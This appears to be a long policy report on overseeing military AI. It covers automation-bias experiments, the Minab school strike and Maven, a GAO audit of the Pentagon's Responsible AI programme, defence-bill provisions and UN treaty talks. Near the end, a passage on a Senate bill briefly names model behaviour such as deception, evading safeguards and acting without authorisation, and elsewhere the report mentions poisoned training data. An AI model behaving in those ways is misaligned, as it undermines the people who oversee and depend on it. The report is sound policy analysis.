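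Experts also defer to automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled medical studies in 2012 and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In three Dutch experiments with more than 2,800 people, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. One experiment tested civil servants soon after a scandal over a government algorithm, which may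 have made them warier.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues gave more than 500 civilians a military task in two experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw brief images of enemies and civilians, then classified one and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgment 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

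For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew the most. These results are a reason to worry about rapid expansion. According to Stanley's figures, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had 1.2 million users by May, but only about 30,000 people had been trained.

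None of these participants selected targets professionally, so the percentages can't be applied directly to Central Command. Targeting staff have training, rules and colleagues who check their work, and they answer for mistakes. Accountability seems to help. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. In another of their studies, though, people working in pairs did about as badly as those working alone.

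Other differences would probably make the problem worse in war. Holbrook's participants made up their own minds before the robot spoke, whereas Maven's users see its recommendation first. Participants could also have noticed that the robot was useless, but software that is right nearly every time gives its users little practice in catching errors. The effect of time pressure is less clear. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology specialists and found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

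Skitka's experiments can explain Minab only to a limited extent, because the students had accurate gauges in front of them and failed to look. A reviewer at Central Command may have had only Maven's recommendation and the false record it was based on. In that case, even a sceptical reviewer would have needed to request new evidence. Either automation bias or a deadline could explain why nobody did.

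### Questions from Congress

The day after the *Times* reported the preliminary finding, House Democrats wrote to Hegseth, according to Common Dreams. They asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* indicates that the lawmakers responsible for overseeing the military could not answer such questions. It quotes one Republican member, Rob Wittman, who was confident that a human remained involved in strikes. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, objected that Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations.

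The 25 senators wrote on 13 July to ask for the complete investigation, a public version, and a plan to prevent another such strike, all by 20 July. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens when they do, and set a deadline of 14 August (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). Kaine's questions address the known cause most directly, because someone had caught the error seven years before the strike but there was no channel for the correction.

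On 16 September witnesses at a hearing in Washington told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The experiments support them up to a point. Approval is a real check when the reviewer has independent evidence, time to use it and a practical way to say no. Cooper's assurance that a human makes every final decision covers none of these. (The House's draft defence bill would require guidelines for AI that influences such decisions, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports.)

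As of 23 October, the Pentagon had kept the investigation secret and had not announced a release date. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth for one on 13 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

### Changes in practice

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the report to come out. In June Cooper sent commanders a memo on their duty to protect civilians, which a spokesman described to Breaking Defense (2026) as a "general reminder". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more public information to its targeting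 process and tightened the rules for updating old targets before a strike.

These changes address the right fault, and software is well suited to comparing thousands of old records with new photographs. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a false record can return unless a person fixes it there. The new checks also rely on AI that can itself be brittle. A program that has learned to recognise schools by their playgrounds may miss a school that has none, and a reviewer who sees no flag may take that as proof the site is safe to attack.

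A flag also has to be able to stop a strike. According to CNN's sources, commanders had warnings in February and went ahead because they were in a hurry. The published descriptions of the new system do not specify whether a named person must clear a flagged target before it can be struck, or whether a commander short of time can dismiss the flag and proceed.

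## Audits and legislation in the United States, 2026

Central Command changed one system, Maven, and only after the strike on the school. GAO had meanwhile spent two years examining the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme across the department. It published its review on 14 October 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to write some of the same ideas into law.

### The council and the empty posts

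The Responsible AI Working Council, established in May 2021, is supposed to bring officials from across the department together to compare methods and solve shared problems. Officials at the Pentagon's AI office admitted to GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the staff had been busy with a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Both were sensible projects, but neither gave the services a place to compare methods.

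According to the review, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the department had problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force, which was setting up its own oversight, struggled to find out what others had already tried. The council has met again since August 2025, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it must meet, so GAO thinks it could easily lapse again.

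The office supporting the council was also understaffed. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office restructured. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. The 2022 plan left most of the work to the services, but three people cannot advise many projects, and officials building AI systems told GAO that they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines.

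The restructuring followed a change in the AI office's supervision. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025. It now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary who set up the Barrier Removal Board. Michael is therefore responsible both for removing obstacles to AI and for the office that might want to keep some of them.

The AI office's records listed 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 tasks as unfinished in April 2026, which means the Pentagon had completed 55% of them in almost four years. This percentage is a poor guide to how much work remains, because appointing an official to lead the work counts as much as building a way to monitor software in the field.

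### Ten projects

GAO also surveyed ten components of the department about one AI project each between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The ten were the five military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their projects included software to recognise targets, process surveillance data and help with tactical decisions.

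| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The six projects with known risks attracted the most attention. But careful teams find risks, so the four projects that had found none may be more worrying, unless their software had a very limited task or had barely been started.

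The answers about requirements matter because testers usually check a system against its written requirements. If none covers reliability in unfamiliar conditions, a brittle recogniser can pass every test. A team can still build good software without such a requirement, but that depends on someone remembering to check how the system performs in those conditions.

Monitoring is the main way to discover distribution shift once troops are using a system. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. Some of the three "don't know" answers may mean that nobody had decided yet. However, the 2021 memo had already included a request for real-time monitoring, and a team that decides late may find that its software doesn't record the data needed for it.

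The survey's findings on formal oversight were better. All ten components had taken at least one step to govern their project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The figure for activities is probably more informative, because an oversight body can exist without reviewing anything.

The Marine Corps complained that it could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, which run much of the most dangerous software. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of companies' proprietary models. Under the 2020 "Traceable" principle, staff are supposed to be able to examine these things.

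None of this broke a rule. Czyz told NPR that the document was a memo, not a department instruction, although people working on AI at the Pentagon understood it to be important.

### Why ten cases cannot stand for 378

GAO cautioned that its survey could not show how common these gaps were. One reason is that its method of choosing projects counted every component once, however many projects the component had. Suppose one component monitors all of its 100 projects and another monitors none of its five. A survey that takes one project from each would give a monitored share of 50%, when the true share is 95%.

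Ten projects would be too few even if GAO had drawn them at random from the whole list. A common way to work out the uncertainty is to find two limits for the true share, *p*:

- the lower limit is the *p* at which the chance of three or more "don't know" answers in ten is 2.5%;
- the upper limit is the *p* at which the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%.

For three answers in ten, the limits are about 7% and 65%, or 25 to 247 of the 378 projects. Officials also told GAO that the real number of uses was probably higher than 378.

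The survey answers are officials' descriptions of their own projects, not test results. GAO updated its summaries of the ten cases to March 2026, but the survey ended five months before Hegseth ordered the department to adopt AI faster. It therefore can't show whether that order made oversight worse, though it would be a useful baseline if GAO asked the same questions again.

Ten cases are enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. If someone at the Pentagon said that every AI project has a monitoring plan, the fact that three officials did not know of one would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

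### A new meaning for Responsible AI

The 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to make AI systems trustworthy so that troops would adopt them sooner. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy redefined the term to mean, in GAO's summary, using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it and directed the AI office to update existing guidance to match.

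The old tenets mostly concerned whether a system works and whether people can oversee it, while the new condition concerns the supplier's terms. A target recogniser that fails in every forest would meet the new condition if its manufacturer set no limits on use, but a reliable model would not if its maker prohibited autonomous killing, as Anthropic did.

The strategy did not openly abandon the older idea of Responsible AI. GAO still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of carrying out its 2020 ethical principles, one of which is reliability. A commander who depends on software whose maker can forbid a lawful mission is arguably acting irresponsibly, but that concern is about control, and calling it Responsible AI too makes the programme harder to audit. An office could report progress on Responsible AI for removing restrictions from its contracts, without running any more tests.

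### What became of the recommendations

In October, GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the staff shortage in the Responsible AI division. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed, and GAO gave no expected completion date. The Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would act.

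The fate of earlier recommendations gives a better idea of what such an agreement is worth:

| Subject | What GAO recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (2022) | Review the department's AI strategy regularly | Done: guidance of March 2024 set up an annual review |
| Collaboration | Improve how parts of the department work together on AI | Still open in May 2026 |
| Buying AI (2023) | Write department-wide guidance for acquiring AI | The Pentagon agreed |
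| Workforce (2023) | Decide who is responsible for defining the AI workforce, and set a timeline | Still open in May 2026 |

The Pentagon has been particularly slow to identify which of its staff work on AI. DefenseScoop reported that nobody was formally responsible for the task and that there was no timeline for finishing it. The Pentagon only partly agreed that it needed a timeline. In August 2024 it told GAO that it would label the relevant jobs in its records by September 2026, but that it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. The department would find it hard to staff an oversight office properly without knowing who its AI experts are.

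The newsletter FEDweek noted that many parts of the department were already buying or developing AI without common guidance. GAO returned to the subject in January 2026. Pentagon officials told GAO that they were not ready to collect lessons from AI purchases because department policy did not require it. Those lessons could include contract terms on testing or rights to data. Without them, one service might repeat another's mistake of not demanding a supplier's test results.

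In November 2024, the department's inspector general had found a related problem while evaluating how the AI office governs and buys AI. It found that the office's role was unclear because key directives were still drafts. The inspector general closed one part of the resulting recommendation after checking that the office had done what it promised. It marked the other part "resolved", which means only that managers had agreed to act or had proposed to.

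Because of this record, GAO suggested that Congress consider passing a law requiring the Pentagon to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and staff, which GAO can't enforce itself.

### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place in the annual defence bill, as Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes. Congress passes that bill every year, so a provision that gets into it has a good chance of becoming law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Many of them promote faster adoption. Several others bear on whether the software works or whether Congress would find out if it didn't:

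| Section | Requirement | Who carries it out | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | A standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles | A team led by the Pentagon's AI office | Method due June 2027 |
| 1535 | A policy for evaluating and governing much more advanced AI | A committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Report due 31 January 2027 |
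| 1534 | Isolated computing environments where staff can try AI safely | A task force under the AI office | Briefing due August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security requirements for AI suppliers, including against poisoned training data | The Pentagon, then its contractors | Update due June 2026 |
| 1061 | Written notice to Congress of any waiver of Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Within 30 days of each waiver |

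Section 1533 comes closest to a general check for brittleness. It requires a team to set performance standards and testing procedures, and to assess systems more thoroughly when their use is riskier. Congress did not set a minimum level of performance itself. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since a number in a law could soon be out of date, but they think terms such as "governance structures" should have been defined more fully.

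They also criticise the timetable. The first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028, two years after the act became law. Under the 30-day target in Hegseth's strategy, the Pentagon could replace a language model several times before the team had assessed any version of it.

A system counts as "major" only if it is in operational use and at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The threshold makes the work manageable, but it is based on the number of users rather than the danger, so an office assistant with 600 users would qualify while a targeting program with 40 might not. It is also unclear how far the team's method would apply to smaller systems.

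Section 1061 adds to earlier reporting requirements on autonomous weapons. In the act for 2024, Congress required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09, and in the act for 2025 it required annual reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and fielded. The notices required by Section 1061 must explain each waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. They must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Congress should therefore know much more about the senior reviews than the public does.

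However, a notice sent after a waiver is granted cannot prevent it, and the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring updates so that a waiver for an urgent need cannot last for years unreported.

Section 1507 of the act also stops the secretary from eliminating certain teams that attack the Pentagon's own systems during operational tests, unless the secretary first makes a specified certification to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to develop testing standards for common uses of AI, including standards for safety and performance.

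Congress enforces most of these provisions itself, through briefings, hearings and control of the budget. This enforcement can be weak, as it was for the committee on advanced AI. The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, but Congress gave the committee no staff or money and required it to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June, there was no public document showing that the committee existed, though it may well have been at work, since the Pentagon did not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked for a briefing on the committee in March.

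Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing security risks. Hegseth had already taken a general position in January, when he put speed ahead of concerns about imperfect alignment. Congress would need to see the reasoning behind a particular decision to know whether anyone had weighed the two.

### The 2027 bill

The House and Senate took different approaches to AI in their versions of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). This version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and military AI. The new policy would have to include ways to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping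 the use of force, but the Pentagon would write the details.

The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, goes much further. It would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control if something fails. Operators would also have to receive enough data to monitor the system, and it would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. After a strike like the one on the Minab school, investigators could use such records to see what the software had recommended and why.

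The bill would also make the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement and prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The database could be the bill's most useful provision for addressing brittleness, because a near miss reveals a weakness before anyone dies from it. Its value would depend on operators recognising and reporting near misses.

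To enforce the technical standard, the testing office would have to ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. This covers the conditions in which brittle systems fail, which a requirement to meet the design specification would not. But "minimise" sets no limit on acceptable failures. The Arms Control Association also points out that the Pentagon wanted to cut the office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

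The Senate bill would also create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, its commander would become the main authority for operational tests of these systems. The services' own agencies already run most trials, but the new command would also be responsible for training with the systems and getting them into use. Its testers would need some protection from a commander who wanted good results, which makes an independent testing office more important.

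The Senate committee generally supported the Pentagon's plans and urged it to "maximize uses" of these technologies. As a precaution, it added an assessment of how AI affects troops' ability to keep essential skills. Operators who have forgotten how to find targets without software are less able to notice when the software is wrong.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, but the Senate's had only passed in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. It has a section for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Another section covers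 the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which the office had removed from its public website in July. A further section covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats. Congress had not yet enacted the text, so neither chamber's rules for autonomous weapons had become law.

### Separate bills

Much of the Senate committee's language came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft two days later. The draft also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes how Kelly aimed to keep human authority over lethal force. If these provisions become law, Pentagon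 reviewers and the testing office would apply them.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would have banned AI from both targeting nuclear weapons and deciding to launch them. The committee left out the targeting ban. The distinction matters because software that proposes targets could influence a nuclear strike without ordering it.

Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, both Democrats, introduced their own proposals on military AI, with more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the Reed and Coons text that the committee chose. Another Senate bill, S. 4656, covers "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evading safeguards or acting without authorisation (U.S. Congress). It also covers dangerous capabilities, such as greater skill at cyberattacks or abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. A target-recognition system that misses tanks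 in snow would fall under the bill only through a broader clause about behaviour that puts operations or personnel at significant risk.

### Should Congress set limits?

The main argument for a statute is that the Pentagon can change or waive its own policy. The 2021 tenets were only a memo, and Hegseth could redefine Responsible AI without a vote. Allison McManus argues in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that the 2027 act should protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. A law would also move part of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon from private contracts to Congress, where voters have some influence.

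Opponents of detailed rules reasonably reply that military AI changes quickly, while Congress often amends its laws slowly. A rule written for today's target recognisers might later prohibit a safer system or require a test that has become useless. The House version reflects some of this caution by leaving the details to the Pentagon. Delaying a weapon for a full review can also be dangerous when troops need it urgently. The Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for such cases, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

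The 1983 law on weapons testing helped protect the testing office's authority from an attempt to narrow it in 1994, which a memo might not have done. But more than 40 years after the law passed, Congress still has not adapted the law's reporting deadline to software.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, keeping some power to waive them, and have the rules expire after one or two years. Congress would then have to review the rules while experience with them was recent, but a reluctant department would have a reason to wait for them to expire. Congress passes a defence act every year, though, so renewing a rule that works should not be very difficult.

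Congress could also require the Pentagon to state the highest failure rate it will accept for each dangerous use, list the conditions in which testers measured the failure rate, and report any change. The Pentagon would keep control of the standard, and Congress would avoid choosing a number that goes out of date.

These laws all need people to carry them out. The Pentagon proposed a deep cut to the testing office even though section 904 requires funding for it, and the Senate's proposed rules would give that office more work. The team under section 1533 depends on an AI office that does not expect to fill its empty Responsible AI posts.

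## Treaty talks and rules outside the United States, 2014–2026

Since 2014, governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines or blinding lasers. Supporters of binding rules want a sixth protocol for autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 the treaty's 128 members again failed to agree to negotiate one.

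### Twelve years of talks

The first meetings, in May 2014, were informal. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which, despite its name, is open to diplomats from every member. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. None of the principles set a standard for how well a weapon has to work.

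The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. At the December 2021 conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), which promotes the laws of war worldwide, urged members to make tangible progress towards binding rules within a year, but they did not. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) describes what the experts had produced by May 2023 as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits that could form the basis of a treaty but needed more specific rules.

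Late that year the members told the group to draft the elements of an "instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, as the talks went on. On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). After 12 years of talks, the members had still not agreed on rules for these weapons.

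### How one state can block a text

The CCW works by consensus. Members do not vote on a text. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and the text fails if a single state does. This makes agreement difficult even when nearly everyone is willing. If each of the 128 members independently had a small chance, *p*, of objecting, the chance of agreement would be:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁸

If each state independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a text would pass only about 28% of the time. Real objections are not independent, since allies tend to act together, but the consensus rule gives great power to any state that is content with the present law.

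The veto also shapes a text long before anyone uses it, because supporters weaken their own proposal to avoid an objection. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this happened at the review conference in November. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the wording then changed as follows:

| When | What members would agree to do |
|---|---|
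| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or only "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
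| About 3:30 a.m. on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold supports a treaty, and the last sessions were closed, so the details depend partly on what delegates told reporters. The account is much more specific about Russia's objections than about American ones, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise names Russia and the United States as the main opponents.

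The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument and will then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The General Assembly also used the verb "elaborate" in 2019, when it set up the talks that produced a binding UN treaty on cybercrime, so critics have made too much of the word. The instrument's unsettled legal status matters more. Any member can veto a protocol in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026, and states that want binding rules have already given up the wording they would have used to insist on them.

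States could also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). After the CCW produced only weak rules on anti-personnel mines, a group of states agreed on a ban outside it in 1997, and states did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. They could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later.

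However, a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of the two bans, and several European countries have recently left the one on mines because they fear Russia. If the countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out of a treaty on them, it would still pressure manufacturers and allies, but it would not require the Pentagon to test anything.

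### What the General Assembly voted for

In the General Assembly no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The table gives the votes of the full Assembly, which are not legally binding:

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
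| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2024 | Military AI in general | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
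| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the vote totals for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states on each side of the 2025 vote.

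The United States changed its vote the most, supporting the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but voting against the one in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. India opposed the first resolution but neither voted against the 2025 one nor abstained. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in 2023 and 2025.

The totals in favour barely changed in the First Committee's votes in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour of that resolution. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), 171 states backed the resolution on military AI led by South Korea and the Netherlands, which now provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, whereas the 2025 version arranged only informal exchanges of views.

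States that vote for these resolutions do not necessarily want a treaty. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons called on the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", which a state can support while hoping that the negotiations never start. A better measure comes from campaigners, who JURIST reports counted 98 states during the November conference that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is about three-quarters of the CCW's membership, enough to win a vote under almost any ordinary rule, though states that are "open to" negotiating can differ widely in how much they want a treaty.

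The resolutions also give testers little guidance. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* summarises the 2024 text on autonomous weapons, which reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. It does not indicate how reliable a weapon must be to comply.

### The case for a binding treaty

The ICRC puts unpredictability at the centre of its case. In ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. It does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Its proposal, which many states support, has two tiers:

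- a ban on weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly;
- limits on all others, covering the types of target, the area, the duration, the situation and the scale of use.

According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a weapon would be too unpredictable if its operator could not foresee the outcome of using force, whether because of the weapon's design or because of how troops used it. The part about use fits brittleness well, because a recogniser that works in the desert could be legal there but illegal, with the same software, in a forest where nobody had tested it.

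In 2021 the ICRC asked that users be able to "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, but it is difficult to decide how much foresight is enough. No one can predict every shot even from a rifle, and states could disagree about whether a 5% error rate is sufficient.

The ICRC also claims that AI makes weapons "exponentially" more unpredictable, particularly when the AI is non-deterministic (the same input can produce different outputs). The ICRC offers no measurement to support this, and randomness is probably the smaller part of the problem. The radar networks that failed at a new viewing angle would give the same wrong answer to the same image every time. Users could not predict the failures because they had no tests at that angle.

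The second tier may do more than the ban to prevent brittle failures. A weapon limited to attacking warships within a few square kilometres of open sea for 20 minutes will encounter far fewer unfamiliar conditions than one that operates across a province for a day. A commander can apply such limits without understanding the neural network, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the commander followed them.

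Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. They and many other governments argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The ICRC adds that early action can work, since the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995 before their use became widespread. That precedent is not very close, because armed forces could do without blinding lasers, whereas many now consider autonomy essential against jamming. Inspectors also cannot tell from a drone's exterior whether its software waits for a human order.

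Even if adopted in full, the ICRC proposal would leave out much of the software that has caused alarm. Like the Pentagon's directive, it covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to Lavender and Maven as long as a person approves each target.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia holds that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. On this view, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The law also forbids indiscriminate weapons, including any whose target recognition is so unreliable that they strike at random. India and Israel have also resisted new binding rules.

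Russia has also argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons may reduce mistakes because machines do not get tired, frightened or angry. That can be true in familiar conditions, but replacing the frightened crew would not have helped when a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, because the error began in the software.

The argument from existing law is weakest on enforcement. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would be legal, and a serious check would include reliability. But each state conducts its own reviews, and few publish any results. The protocol also does not specify which conditions testers must cover or what error rate makes a weapon indiscriminate. A new treaty could fill these gaps, although the ICRC's June 2026 paper does not propose any tests.

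### The case for voluntary norms

The United States also considers existing law a sound basis, but it has supported additional norms as long as they are voluntary. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration commits them to testing and off-switch requirements much like those in the Pentagon's 2020 principles.

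The voluntary approach deals with reliability more practically than most of the treaty proposals. Governments can agree on a voluntary text much faster, revise it as the technology changes, and include countries that would never accept a binding one. However, a state that finds the norms inconvenient can ignore them without breaking the law. The American change of vote in 2025 shows how quickly a new government can turn against a process its predecessor supported.

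Companies may soon have voluntary norms as well. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes plans by the UN's disarmament research institute for a forum on military AI and guidelines for industry. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, argued that companies' design decisions determine whether these systems are "ultimately reliable, predictable" and able to operate lawfully. All five major nuclear powers helped pay for the centre that runs the work, so Russia and the United States are at least willing to fund research on reliability.

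### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of meetings in 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. These cover decision-support software as well as weapons, and companies and researchers attend along with governments. Nothing signed there is binding:

| Summit | Document | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
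|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Reuters reported that the A Coruña document contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The organisers had not invited Russia to the first summit, and Russia has not endorsed any of the three documents.

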